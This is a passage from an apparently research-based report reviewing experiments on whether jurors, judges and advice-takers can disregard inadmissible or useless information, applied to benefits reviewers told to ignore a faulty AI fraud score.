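Hougham's experiment combined an early warning with suspicion of lawyers' motives. Before the trial summary, about a third of the jurors read no warning, another third read a general warning that they might have to ignore some evidence, and the rest read a warning that also questioned why lawyers introduce evidence they know to be inadmissible. Guilty votes fell from 37% with no warning to 29% with the general warning and 26% with the warning about lawyers' motives, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).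 On a more sensitive measure, jurors' average estimate of the likelihood that the defendant had committed the crime was 59% with no warning and 47% with the warning about lawyers' motives, a statistically significant difference.

However, Hougham had predicted that the warning would matter most when the judge excluded the hair match for procedural reasons, and the verdicts and likelihood ratings showed no such pattern. Jurors who read the suspicious warning gave less weight to the other evidence and thought less of the prosecutor, instead of disregarding the right evidence. A similar warning in a benefits office might lead reviewers to approve more claims overall, including some that the documents gave good reason to deny.

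McCowan (2022), in *Moral Foundations and Prejudicial Evidence*, changed what the instruction said about jurors' own values. McCowan drew on moral foundations theory, which holds that people differ in how much they care about values such as authority and purity, and that these values shape their quick judgements of others. The new wording did not help people disregard prejudicial evidence in either of two experiments, one with 544 people who read a sexual assault case and one with 509 who read an assault and battery case.

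### A package of four remedies

Sandberg and colleagues tested whether several remedies would work better together. They used a method from public health in which researchers test the parts of a treatment before they test the whole. All participants in their first study read the bar-fight case and the judge's instruction to disregard the defendant's old conviction. Sandberg and colleagues then added or left out each of four remedies:

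- suspicion, in which the defence lawyer asks why the prosecution mentioned the conviction and suggests that its case must be weak;
- a substantive reason, in which the judge explains that the conviction is too old and that the rules treat old convictions as less relevant;
- commitment, in which jurors promise at the start to disregard any inadmissible evidence;
- advice, in which jurors suggest how future jurors could disregard such evidence.

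Commitment comes from research on car sales, where customers who have agreed to a low price often still buy the car after the price rises. Advice comes from research showing that customers are more willing to buy from a company that has asked for their opinion.

The 322 participants were spread over all 16 possible combinations, about 20 in each. No single remedy had a significant effect, nor did any pair or trio. Only the interaction among all four was significant (p = 0.03). Sandberg and colleagues report that acquittals rose from 48% among people who received no remedy to 60% among those who received all four.

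The 48% figure is a mistake, because it is the average across all 16 groups. The statistical model codes each remedy as +1 if a juror received it and −1 if not, so its baseline is the overall average. Adding up the published coefficients for a particular group gives the logarithm of its odds of acquittal, from which its rate can be calculated. The sums below list the baseline, then the terms for single remedies, pairs and trios, and finally the four-way term.

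no remedies: −0.07 − 0.11 + 0.10 − 0.00 + 0.25 = 0.17, or 54% acquitted

all four: −0.07 + 0.11 + 0.10 + 0.00 + 0.25 = 0.39, or 60% acquitted

The improvement is therefore about 6 percentage points, in groups so small that one person's vote changes the result by 5 points. The same coefficients imply that 65% of people acquitted when they received every remedy except the judge's explanation, which is a better result than the full package produced.

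The significant term, 0.25, is also added in both sums, so it raises acquittals as much for people who received no remedies as for people who received all four. In this kind of model, a four-way term compares people who received an even number of remedies (none, two or four) with people who received an odd number. No theory of how jurors think predicts that difference. Sandberg and colleagues ran 15 tests without correcting for their number, arguing that the tests were independent. But with 15 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95<sup>15</sup>, or about 54%.

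The second study is a fairer test of the package, because Sandberg and colleagues had chosen it in advance and assigned about 155 people to each of four groups. With the package, 37.2% voted guilty, compared with 46.5% with the ordinary instruction, but the differences across all four groups were not significant (p = 0.371). The direct comparison between the package and the ordinary instruction gave p = 0.049 on a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence that the package lowers convictions, and p = 0.098 on the usual two-tailed test. A one-tailed test is defensible when researchers predict the direction beforehand, as these did, but it is a poor choice in a field where instructions sometimes backfire.

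Sandberg and colleagues also overstate the effect when they write that jurors given the ordinary instruction were 1.47 times more likely to convict. That figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the conviction rates is 1.25.

Even if the difference is real, it does not show that the package removes bias, because the old conviction had hardly biased jurors. Removing only its influence would have returned guilty votes to about 43.5%, the rate among people who had never heard about the conviction, but the package lowered them to 6.3 points below that rate.

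Jurors who received the package may have been overcorrecting, although the 6.3-point gap could be due to chance. Unlike the unexposed group, they had also heard the defence lawyer argue that the prosecution's case was weak. That argument could have lowered convictions even if jurors gave no thought to the old conviction, much as Hougham's suspicious warning weakened the evidence in general. A better test would use evidence that clearly biases jurors, such as a confession, and would also give the commitment and advice to a group that never hears that evidence. If convictions fell in that group too, the remedies would be making jurors more lenient rather than helping them disregard evidence.

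### People who cannot and people who will not

Jurors who fail to disregard evidence may be unable to, or they may be unwilling because they think it is true. Kassin and Sommers's results point to the second explanation. If jurors could not control the influence of a confession, the judge's reason for excluding it should not matter much.

Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Intentionally "Biased"* that unwillingness to ignore information explains much more than jurors' behavior. They returned to classic experiments on hindsight bias, in which people who know the answer to a question overestimate how many others would get it right. Psychologists had treated this as a failure to ignore the answer. But according to Chicago Booth Review's *You Can't Ignore What You Already Know—Unless You Really Want To* (2019), 73% of participants in the first new study thought that knowing the answer would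 make their estimates more accurate, so they probably weren't trying to ignore it.

In another study, Dietvorst and Simonsohn first asked people whether they would use the correct answer if they had it, then gave it to some of them, chosen at random. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias. This is good evidence that wanting to use information matters, but the researchers did not randomly assign who wanted to use it, so the people who did may also have been worse at ignoring it.

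Dietvorst and Simonsohn's last study was a mock trial with 571 participants, in which a man accused of killing two people confessed on an intercepted phone call. They again found that jurors treated an unreliable recording differently from an illegal one, and that this difference depended on whether jurors wanted to use the call. When the judge explained what would follow if courts allowed searches without a warrant, guilty votes fell, although the recording was as believable as before. This is the best evidence that people can sometimes set aside information they believe, if someone persuades them that they should.

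Engel and colleagues had less success with persuasion in their wiretap experiment, which randomly assigned 352 people to four versions of the instruction. The guilty rate was 56% among people who never heard the recording and 94% among people who heard it with no instruction. For the four versions, the reported odds imply the following guilty rates.

| Version of the instruction | Guilty votes | Residual influence |
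|---|---|---|
| Disregard the recording | 82% | 0.69 |
| Explanation that the wiretap violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% | 0.70 |
| Warning that disregarding is hard, with a request to make an effort | 75% | About 0.5 |
| Bonus of $0.50 for matching the majority of people who never heard the recording | 75% | About 0.5 |

The constitutional explanation did no better than the plain instruction. People may need to hear why a rule is worth keeping, not just that someone broke it, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. Asking for effort may have helped a little, but the 7-point difference could be due to chance, since each group had only about 88 people.

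The bonus paid people to decide as if they had not heard the confession, which could have tested whether they were unwilling to ignore it. But 56% of the unexposed group had voted guilty, so a guilty vote earned the money. A participant who ignored the confession completely and guessed the majority correctly would also have voted guilty, so the 75% does not measure how well people disregarded it.

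Some influence remains even when people have no evident reason to want to use the information. In Golding and Hauselt's teaching assistant experiment, nearly half of the effect remained after students learned that the unflattering story was about somebody else. Unwillingness to disregard information explains why the reason given for an instruction matters so much, but it probably doesn't explain all of the influence that remains when the reason is good.

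The two explanations lead to different predictions about overseers. Suppose first that the output is wrong, for example because the system merged two claimants' records. If overseers fail because they are unwilling to ignore the output, the benefits reviewer should be able to ignore the score once she believes the technical team. The team should therefore show her the merged record instead of sending a sterner order. A general warning that the system makes errors would tell her less, because this score could still be right. If overseers fail because they are unable to ignore the output, the score will still have some influence on how she reads the address gap, even if she fully accepts the correction. Explaining the fault further will not remove that influence.

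Kassin and Sommers's result gives some hope in this case, but her task is harder than their jurors' because she learns about the error after reading the file. The jurors knew that the wiretap was unreliable while much of the evidence was still to come.

Now suppose the score is accurate but the agency had no right to use the data behind it. An unwilling reviewer will want to use the score because it helps her avoid paying a fraudulent claim, and she may think using it is responsible. The agency cannot honestly tell her the score is unreliable, so it cannot use the remedy with the best record. It would have to persuade her that protecting people's data matters more than catching this claimant. An unable reviewer, by contrast, should have about as much trouble ignoring the accurate score as the wrong one, because the reason for the order doesn't affect what she can put out of mind.

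An agency could test whether reviewers are unable or unwilling to ignore a score by giving them the same files and scores, then telling some that the scores are wrong and others that they are accurate but must not be used. If the scores influence the second group much more, unwillingness is a large part of the problem. Any influence that remains in the first group is a rough measure of inability, provided that those reviewers believe the scores are wrong. A reviewer who trusts the software more than the technical team may keep using a faulty score because she thinks it is right.

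Sommers and Kassin later reported in *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony* that selective compliance was stronger among jurors who enjoy thinking hard, and that these jurors sometimes overcorrected. An agency that picks its most thoughtful reviewers as overseers may therefore get people who are good at dropping a score they believe is wrong, but who also overcorrect or keep using a score they believe is right despite the instruction.

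## Experiments with sitting judges

Judges are a closer comparison to a trained overseer than mock jurors. Most jurors first learn of a rule of evidence when a judge orders them to follow it, and they may not see the reason for it. Judges know the rules, generally accept the reasons for them and often have to follow them themselves. In a bench trial, which has no jury, the judge both rules on which evidence is admissible and decides the case. She may have to listen to a recording, exclude it and then reach a verdict as if she had never heard it.

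Wistrich and colleagues give several reasons why judges might be better than jurors at disregarding inadmissible material. Judges are probably better educated, understand what the rule is for, and have had years of practice. But they also see far more inadmissible material than jurors do, may be too confident in their own detachment to avoid it, and usually decide alone. All of this could also be true of an experienced benefits reviewer.

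Wistrich and colleagues tested whether judges can disregard inadmissible information by giving questionnaires to 265 American judges at five training conferences. The judges' average experience on the bench ranged from 7 to 14 years across the conferences. They decided several hypothetical cases, and for each case some judges read a version with the inadmissible information and others read a version without it. Where judges had to rule on whether to admit the information, the right-hand column covers only those who excluded it.

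| Information | Result | Judges who never saw it | Judges who had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Mean damages | $1,396,000 (47 judges) | $612,000 (53) |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Mean damages | $808,000 (37) | $2,210,000 (38) |
| Privileged tape | Found for plaintiff | 56% (25 of 45) | 29% (7 of 24) |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 49% (27 of 55) | 20% (7 of 35) |
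| Plaintiff's old conviction | Mean damages | $778,000 (43) | $685,000 (61) |
| Facts covered by a cooperation agreement | Mean sentence | 78 months (12) | 85.9 months (13) |
| What a search found | Judged the search justified | 24% (11 of 46) | 28% (13 of 47) |
| Confession taken after a request for a lawyer | Convicted | 18% (9 of 51) | 21% (11 of 53) |

### Information that influenced the judges

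In the settlement scenario, judges set damages for a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm in a crash with a delivery company's truck. The company admitted fault. The judges had earlier presided over failed settlement talks, and in some versions the teacher's lawyer had demanded a specific sum during those talks. The questionnaire included a reminder that the talks were inadmissible. Even so, a demand of $175,000 more than halved the mean award, and a demand of $10 million nearly tripled it.

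The means overstate how far a typical judge moved, because a few very large awards raise them. The low demand lowered the median award from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high demand raised it from $700,000 to $1,000,000. The means are also imprecise. The two comparison groups read almost identical cases with no demand, yet their means differ by $588,000, possibly by chance. But each demand shifted small and large awards alike, and statistical tests that limit the influence of extreme awards confirm both effects.

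A number can influence judges even when they have rejected the argument that contained it. *The Psychology of Trial Judging* (Vidmar, 2011) describes an earlier experiment by the same three researchers. They asked some judges to rule on a claim that an injury case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Most judges rejected the claim, but they then awarded less than judges who had never considered it.

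The privileged tape came from a case in which a consultant said that a film studio had promised him credit as a producer. The studio's president had suffered a stroke and could not testify. On the tape, the consultant told a lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. This was the best evidence in the case, but the law protects such conversations so that clients can be frank. Of the 36 judges who learned what was on the tape, 24 ruled it privileged, and only 7 of those found for the consultant. Some judges wrote that they would withdraw from the case, including one who added a box labelled "recuse self" to the form and ticked it.

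In the third scenario, a student stood trial for sexually assaulting a woman at a fraternity party. He wanted to call witnesses to testify that she often had casual sex when drunk. Arizona law excludes such evidence, and 35 of the 48 judges who read about it ruled it out. They convicted less than half as often as judges who had not seen it. Wistrich and colleagues warn that the woman's sexual history closely resembled the defendant's account of the night, so a less similar history might have had a smaller effect.

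The judges who excluded the tape or the sexual history were not a random selection, since others in the same groups chose to admit it. Comparing all the judges who saw the information with all those who did not avoids this problem. Of the judges who knew about the tape, 28% found for the consultant, compared with 56% of those who did not. Of the judges who knew about the sexual history, 17% convicted the student, compared with 49% of those who did not. These figures include judges who thought they were free to use the information, so they are not a clean test of disregarding it either. But both ways of counting show a large effect.

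The old conviction had a weaker effect. The plaintiff had badly injured his arm in an accident with a faulty machine, and the manufacturer suggested that he was exaggerating. Fourteen years earlier, a court had convicted him of swindling elderly people out of their savings. Judges who excluded the conviction awarded 12% less on average, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.075). Without one judge's award of $10 million, the mean among judges who excluded the conviction would have been about $530,000, and the difference would have been larger. Old convictions barely changed verdicts in the lay experiments by Engel and colleagues and by Sandberg and colleagues, but a fraud conviction is unusually relevant when the plaintiff's honesty about his injury is in dispute.

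The cooperation agreement experiment involved only 28 federal judges, but its result is the most revealing for oversight. The judges had to sentence a man for possessing methamphetamine, and federal guidelines gave a range of 78 to 97 months. He had agreed to help the prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them against him. In one version, he revealed that he had helped his cousin make the drug and that the cousin's 15-year-old girlfriend had tested it for them. The prosecutors broke their promise and asked the judge to use a much higher range.

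Of the 15 judges who received this request, 13 refused it. But seven of the 13 then sentenced the man to more than the minimum, at an average of about 93 months. In the comparison group, 12 judges gave exactly 78 months. Wistrich and colleagues excluded a thirteenth, who went below the range, but including that judge would have made the effect larger. Like a log of overrides, a log of the judges' decisions on the request would record that 13 rejected it as improper, but not the extra months it caused.

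None of these experiments included judges who saw the information and were free to use it without having chosen to admit it, so residual influence cannot be computed. The closest substitute is the judges who admitted the evidence, but each relevant scenario had only 12 or 13 of them, and they probably admitted it because they found it convincing. One judge said he had let in the sexual history because it seemed so relevant. Using these judges for comparison would probably make those who excluded the evidence look better at disregarding it than they were.

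### The search and the confession

The judges did much better in the other two scenarios. In one, a police officer outside a concert smelled what he believed to be burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. Some judges had to decide whether to grant a warrant to search the trunk. Others learned that he had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that evening. They had to decide whether what he knew beforehand justified the search. Learning what he had found made almost no difference to how the judges ruled.

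Wistrich and colleagues were surprised, because nearly every study of hindsight finds that knowing an outcome makes people think it was more predictable. Earlier studies had found this in judges too.

The other scenario was a trial for armed robbery. The police kept questioning a suspect after he had twice asked for a lawyer, and two hours later he confessed. His written account matched the crime perfectly, including the ski mask and gun thrown away outside the shop, which the police had not mentioned to him. Of the 54 judges who read the confession, 53 excluded it. Of those 53, 21% convicted him on the remaining evidence, compared with 18% of judges who never knew of the confession.

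This success is more impressive because the judges had good reason to believe the confession, which the law excluded to protect the right to a lawyer. Mock jurors find it particularly hard to disregard evidence of this kind.

### How secure the successes are

Both scenarios had about 50 judges in each group, too few to rule out a moderate bias. Wistrich and colleagues calculated that the confession experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 67% chance for 20 points and 26% for 10. A rough 95% confidence interval for the confession's effect runs from a conviction rate 12 points lower to one 18 points higher. For the search, the interval runs from 14 points below the comparison group to 21 points above it.

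The evidence that judges were better at ignoring the confession than the tape is also weaker than the table suggests. The tape changed decisions by 26 points and the confession by 3. If the true effects were the same size, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The evidence that judges were better at ignoring the confession than the sexual history is stronger, because chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed only about three times in a hundred.

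A second doubt is that the robbery case was weak. The police had little more than a car with a similar number plate and a cashier who thought the suspect's voice sounded right. An 18% conviction rate leaves plenty of room for a confession to raise it, but a verdict of guilty or not guilty may not show that a judge's mind has changed. A judge might become nearly certain that the man was guilty and still acquit him because the admissible evidence fell so far short of proof.

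Something like this happened in an early version of the sexual assault scenario. Only 4 of 33 judges convicted without reading the sexual history, and 1 of 33 convicted after reading it. Convictions were already so rare that the history could hardly reduce them, but judges who had read it reported more confidence in their acquittals. When Wistrich and colleagues rewrote the case with stronger evidence, the history did affect verdicts. They did not ask judges in the robbery case how likely it was that the defendant had committed the crime.

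Weak evidence alone probably does not explain the result, though. The students in Kassin and Sommers's wiretap experiment also read a weak case, and 24% of those who never heard of the recorded confession convicted. Wistrich and colleagues report that 79% convicted when the judge admitted the recording and 55% when he excluded it as illegal, which gives a residual influence of 0.56. The excluded confession therefore raised the conviction rate by 31 points among the students, compared with 3 points among the judges. Even the top of the judges' confidence interval, 18 points, is well below 31. Wistrich and colleagues also cite a 1973 experiment by Stanley Sue and colleagues, in which an inadmissible recording biased mock jurors only when the other evidence was weak.

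The remaining concern is that the judges were filling in a form about a hypothetical case, so freeing the robber had no real consequences. Wistrich and colleagues concede this but point out that judges in real jury trials often exclude evidence knowing that the prosecution will fail without it.

### Why judges might succeed in some cases only

Wistrich and colleagues think that the judges who failed to disregard the information were trying to follow the rules and did not notice its influence. The judges may instead have been able to ignore it but preferred the outcome they thought just. For example, a judge who has heard the consultant admit that he never asked for the credit may be unwilling to make the studio pay for denying it.

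They answer mainly with the settlement scenario. They argue it is hard to believe that judges thought it just to award the teacher less after a low demand and more after a high one. This argument is stronger for the high demand. If a plaintiff says he would accept $175,000, a judge might deliberately decide that $1.4 million is too much. She learns little from a demand of $10 million except that his lawyer is ambitious, so she has no good reason to want to use it. For the tape and the sexual history, the experiments cannot show whether judges were unable to disregard the information or unwilling to.

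Neither account explains why the search and the confession were different. Both involved constitutional rights, but Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges take attorney-client privilege any less seriously. They suggest that the prospect of an appeal may matter. A higher court can reverse a guilty verdict or a ruling that upholds a search, but it cannot reverse an acquittal and rarely changes an award of damages. If so, an agency's reviewers might ignore a faulty score more reliably when someone checks their decisions. However, no court was going to review an anonymous questionnaire, so the prospect of an appeal could have affected the judges' answers only through habit.

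A simpler explanation for the search rulings is that judges follow rules of thumb. A judge who has heard many officers say they smelled drugs may have a settled view of whether that is enough. She can then rule without estimating how likely the officer was to find anything, so knowing what he found has little effect on her ruling. She has no such rule for deciding what an arm is worth. If this is right, a benefits reviewer should find it easier to ignore a score when deciding whether a claimant has supplied the required form than when deciding whether he seems honest.

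Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have known the confession was affecting them and demanded stronger proof to compensate. Vidmar describes a later experiment that fits this idea. Judges gave Black defendants harsher penalties after subtle cues about race, but White judges showed no bias against Black defendants when the case stated the defendant's race openly. Perhaps judges correct for an influence they recognize as dangerous. But recognizing it cannot be enough, because the defence lawyer in the sentencing scenario objected openly to the broken promise and the sentences still rose.

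Another possible explanation is that judges find it easier to disregard evidence against a defendant than evidence in his favour. The confession favoured the prosecution, and the sexual history favoured the defence. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan's mock jurors also ignored inadmissible evidence for the prosecution but not for the defence. The sentencing scenario again does not fit, since the information there hurt the defendant, although his guilt was already settled.

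With two successes among seven scenarios, almost any two-part theory will find some support. To test such a theory, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time, for example by using the same confession in a strong case and a weak one.

### Judges and jurors compared

Landsman and Rakos (1994) compared judges and laypeople most directly, in *A preliminary inquiry into the effect of potentially biasing information on judges*. They gave both the same hypothetical lawsuit over a product. The inadmissible information was that the defendant had taken steps after the accident to prevent another. American law generally excludes this information from such cases so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. Unlike Wistrich and colleagues, they used all three groups needed to measure an instruction's effect.

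Vidmar reports that the information affected both judges and laypeople, and that telling them it was inadmissible made no detectable difference to either group. This result suggests, but does not prove, that the residual influence is near 1.

Wistrich and colleagues call the study helpful but preliminary, because it tested one kind of evidence and told the judges that a colleague had already excluded it. Judges normally make that ruling themselves, and being told how to think may have made them resist. This difference weakens the study as a test of bench trials but makes it more useful for AI oversight, because the benefits reviewer also learns from someone else, the technical team, that the fraud score is invalid.

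Real trials provide a looser comparison between judges and juries. According to Vidmar, they agree on the verdict in about 80% of cases. When they disagree in criminal cases, the judge is usually more inclined to convict. One likely reason is that judges often know about a defendant's criminal record when the jury does not. If so, judges are using information they tell jurors to ignore. But they may also have a lower standard for reasonable doubt.

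Vidmar also raises a doubt about all the questionnaire studies. A short written case makes the inadmissible item unusually prominent, whereas in a real trial it competes with much other evidence and the arguments of two lawyers. Wistrich and colleagues accept this for some of their scenarios but not for the tape. More detail about the film deal would not make the consultant's admission less important. A longer case file would not make an AI recommendation less important either.

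### Judges who know the file

In Germany, judges usually read the investigators' file before they hear a criminal case. The legal scholar Bernd Schünemann tested how this affects verdicts in a series of experiments, first published in the 1980s. Judges who had read the file before the trial convicted more often than judges who had not. At least one of the experiments was very small by current standards. Some of the extra convictions may also have been correct, since a file can contain real evidence of guilt.

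His experiments test the effect of prior knowledge without an instruction to disregard it, so they cannot show how well judges would obey one. They do resemble the usual work of an overseer who reads an official account of what is wrong with a case before looking at the evidence.

A judge's own earlier decision may influence her more than someone else's. Legal Cheek's *How to hack a judge’s brain with science*, an article for lawyers, describes an experiment in which some judges had denied a defendant bail and others learned that another judge had done so. Those who had denied it themselves were almost three times as likely to convict as the others. However, the judges who denied bail may already have found the evidence strong, and so been more likely to convict anyway. If the earlier decision itself has an effect, a reviewer who has provisionally agreed with a recommendation will find it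 harder to disregard than one who has only read it.

### What expertise buys

Expertise helps judges recognize which information they should ignore, though not perfectly. Nearly all of them excluded the confession, but a third admitted the tape, which Wistrich and colleagues think the law protects. Expertise may also make decisions more consistent. Vidmar cites a study by Roselle Wissler and colleagues in which judges generally awarded lower and less variable damages than laypeople did. But consistent decisions can still be biased if the same number has influenced everyone. Judges are not always consistent, either. In the sentencing scenario, all 12 judges in the comparison group gave 78 months, but sentences varied among the 13 who had seen the forbidden facts and refused to use them.

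Judges with more years on the bench were not clearly better at ignoring inadmissible evidence in any of the six scenarios where Wistrich and colleagues checked. Almost all the judges were experienced, so this is little evidence of how they would compare with beginners, but it suggests that further practice at excluding evidence stops helping at some point. Judges may learn little from practice because they never find out what they would have awarded if they had not heard the settlement demand, and benefits reviewers lack this kind of feedback too.

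The strongest evidence that expertise helps comes from the confession experiment, where judges seem to have disregarded the confession, something student jurors could not do. The judges had known the rule for years, agreed almost unanimously that it applied, and were making a familiar kind of decision. A reviewer told that a fraud score is invalid has at most the first of these advantages, and usually only if her agency has trained her in what to do. Despite their training, the judges could not reliably ignore a figure when they had to choose one themselves. Wistrich and colleagues therefore recommend that a judge who has heard the settlement talks should not also set the damages.

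## Laboratory studies of why known information keeps its influence

Experienced judges accepted the rule against using settlement talks, yet a demand made in those talks still changed what they awarded. Psychologists have several explanations for such failures, which suggest different remedies. If reviewers use an AI score because they resist being told to ignore it, the agency should explain why the score is wrong instead of only forbidding its use. If the score has already changed how a reviewer read the file, an explanation comes too late, and the agency needs a reviewer who has never seen it.

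### Resistance to the order

Jack Brehm argued in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966) that people who believe they are free to do something want to restore that freedom when it is threatened. In an early experiment by Brehm and colleagues, students rated four records and expected to choose one to keep. Some then learned that the record they had ranked third was unavailable, and they rated it more highly than before.

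A benefits reviewer whose job is to exercise judgement may similarly resent a memo that forbids her to consider a score in the file, and give the score more weight as a result. Reactance should be strongest when the order is blunt and she wanted to use the score. It should be weaker if she already thinks the score is worthless, because the memo then doesn't stop her from doing anything she wanted to do.

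Reactance theory has done well in research on persuasion, where forceful messages tend to make people angry and prompt them to argue back. It has less support as an explanation of why people fail to disregard information. Instructions to disregard evidence uncommonly backfire in mock-jury studies, and when they do, jurors may be inferring that the evidence matters rather than defending their freedom. Wistrich and colleagues cite a trial manual warning lawyers that asking for a limiting instruction shows the jury they consider the evidence relevant. Most instructions remove some of the information's influence, and reactance does not explain why the rest remains.

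### Trying not to think about it

The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Wistrich and colleagues quote, wrote that "it is inherently impossible to will an empty mind". Daniel Wegner and colleagues tested a similar idea in 1987. They asked students to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students kept ringing the bell. When the researchers then asked them to think of the bear, they did so more often than students who had not first been asked to suppress the thought.

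According to Wegner's ironic process theory (1994), suppressing a thought involves two mental processes. One searches for something else to think about, which takes effort. The other checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, which takes little effort but keeps the thought active. When a person is tired or busy, the search weakens but the checking continues, so the unwanted thought comes to mind more often than if they had never tried to avoid it.

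Later meta-analyses support part of the theory. Jonathan Abramowitz and colleagues (2001) pooled 28 controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound once people stopped suppressing a thought. A 2020 meta-analysis by Deming Wang and colleagues also found a rebound, but found that the thought became more frequent during suppression only when people were also doing another demanding task.

On this theory, a reviewer with forty files to finish by Friday is the one most likely to keep thinking of the number 87. But these studies mostly measure how often a thought occurs or how easily it comes to mind, not whether people use it in a decision. If the theory is right, the agency should tell her which documents to base her decision on, rather than tell her to put the score out of her mind.

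### A file read in the wrong light

Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994) use the term mental contamination for cases where a person's judgement is influenced in a way she does not want and cannot observe or control. They argue that she can correct for the influence only if she knows it is there, wants to remove it, knows its direction and size, and can adjust her judgement by that amount. An instruction to disregard a recommendation can make a reviewer aware of its influence and persuade her to remove it, but she cannot learn the size of the influence from the instruction.

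An experiment by Nisbett and Wilson (1977) shows why people have trouble sensing how much something has influenced their judgment. Students watched a videotaped interview with a college instructor who spoke English with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students did not think their general opinion of him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

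The benefits reviewer may make the same mistake with the address gap, which she sees as separate evidence of fraud. When she tries to discount the score, she ignores the number but still suspects fraud. Kassin and Sommers's jurors seem to have done much the same with the illegal wiretap.

This explanation is weak because it fits almost any result. Reviewers will correct too little if they underestimate the score's influence and too much if they overestimate it, so mental contamination predicts errors but not their direction, unless researchers first learn how large people believe the influence to be. It predicts more firmly that asking reviewers whether a score influenced them will be a poor way to find out.

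### Advice that people know is useless

The best evidence that people can be unable, and not just unwilling, to ignore information comes from research on anchoring and advice. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. On average, the median estimate rose by about 0.36 percentage points for each one-point increase in the number on the wheel.

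The wheel's number obviously had nothing to do with Africa, but nobody had told the participants to ignore it, and they had to compare it with the answer. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments closer to the overseer's situation. People estimated quantities and received advice that the researchers introduced as useless, but still adjusted their estimates toward it.

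Some participants may have adjusted toward the advice on purpose. A person who is told that advice is useless may still suspect it has some value and decide to use it a little. Dietvorst and Simonsohn's work on hindsight suggests that many supposed failures to ignore information are choices of this kind. But when Schultze and colleagues controlled for intentional use of the advice, the adjustment remained. This is the most direct evidence that information can influence people who don't want to use it, although the control depends on how well researchers can tell what people intended.

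Schultze and colleagues also found that the part of the adjustment due to anchoring did not depend on the quality of the advice. This suggests that part of the weight people give to advice is deliberate and falls when they learn that the advice is bad. The rest comes from merely having seen the number and does not change when they learn this. An instruction to disregard the advice works on the deliberate part, so it should usually reduce the advice's influence but seldom eliminate it. Most of the mock-jury experiments with strong evidence found this pattern.

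The remaining influence is probably modest. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) summarizes these experiments together with earlier work by Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger. It reports that people moved almost 50% of the way toward advice they considered perfect, about 30% toward average advice and only about 10% toward bad advice. As a rough guide, then, useless advice gets a weight of 0.10. If people would otherwise have given the advice a weight of 0.50, residual influence is 0.10/0.50, or 0.2. If they would have given it 0.30, residual influence is about 0.33.

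A reviewer might think a claimant needs 20 hours of home care a week, then see a recommendation of 12 and learn that it is worthless. If the recommendation still has a weight of 0.10 in her decision, she grants 19.2 hours, and the claimant loses 48 minutes of care a week. Nobody would notice this in a single file, but if the same fault affected 1,000 similar claimants, they would lose 800 hours a week in total. In a yes-or-no decision, a small shift in the reviewer's opinion changes the result only in close cases.

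These findings seem at odds with the usual complaint that people take too little advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% when the descriptions were neutral and 48% when they suggested high quality. People should generally move about halfway toward an adviser who is as good as they are. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants trusted themselves too much even with detailed feedback, and on average missed 13% of the accuracy that the advice could have given them.

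People can both underuse good advice and overuse useless advice, because they change the weight they give advice too little when its quality changes. The 32% in the meta-analysis doesn't show a failure to disregard advice, since a novice's advice can still be worth something and nobody had told participants to ignore it. But the narrow range from 32% to 48% suggests that a warning about poor quality will affect reviewers much less than an agency might hope.

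#### How a worthless number gets in

In an earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, Schultze (2010) tested advice that should have been easy to ignore. Participants believed that a computer had generated the numbers at random, and they were told that the numbers had no validity. They still gave the numbers some weight, though far less than they gave advice from supposedly competent advisers.

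Schultze offers two explanations. People may misjudge whether the numbers are valid, perhaps because a random number sometimes looks like a sensible answer. They may also test the number by looking for reasons it could be right, and so bring to mind knowledge that supports it. For example, a reviewer who sees 12 hours asks herself whether 12 could be enough, and remembers that the claimant's sister lives nearby and that he can cook. She rejects the 12, but still has the sister and the cooking in mind when she chooses her own figure.

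Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, similarly suggest that an anchor makes people think more about the features it shares with the thing they are judging and less about the features that differ. An older theory held that people start at the anchor and adjust away from it step by step, but stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence for this one-way adjustment. Under the older theory, an overseer could correct the error by moving further from the anchor, but if the anchor has changed which facts she remembers, she would do better to look for facts that point the other way.

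Another explanation is social. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer suggested that people give even poor advice a token weight so that the adviser will keep helping them, as Treffenstädt (2017) reports in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*. This could explain some of the influence of a colleague's opinion. It is a poor explanation for the influence of numbers that people believe a computer drew at random, because there is no adviser whose help they might lose.

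*Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019) compared real advice with arbitrary anchors in four experiments. The anchors had less weight than the advice but still systematically moved people's final judgements. The advice's influence depended on whether it addressed the item being judged, not on whether it supposedly came from a human or a computer. In the case of the merged record, the technical team may therefore reduce the influence of the score of 87 by explaining that it describes another claimant. The explanation is unlikely to remove all of that influence, because even arbitrary anchors affected people's judgements.

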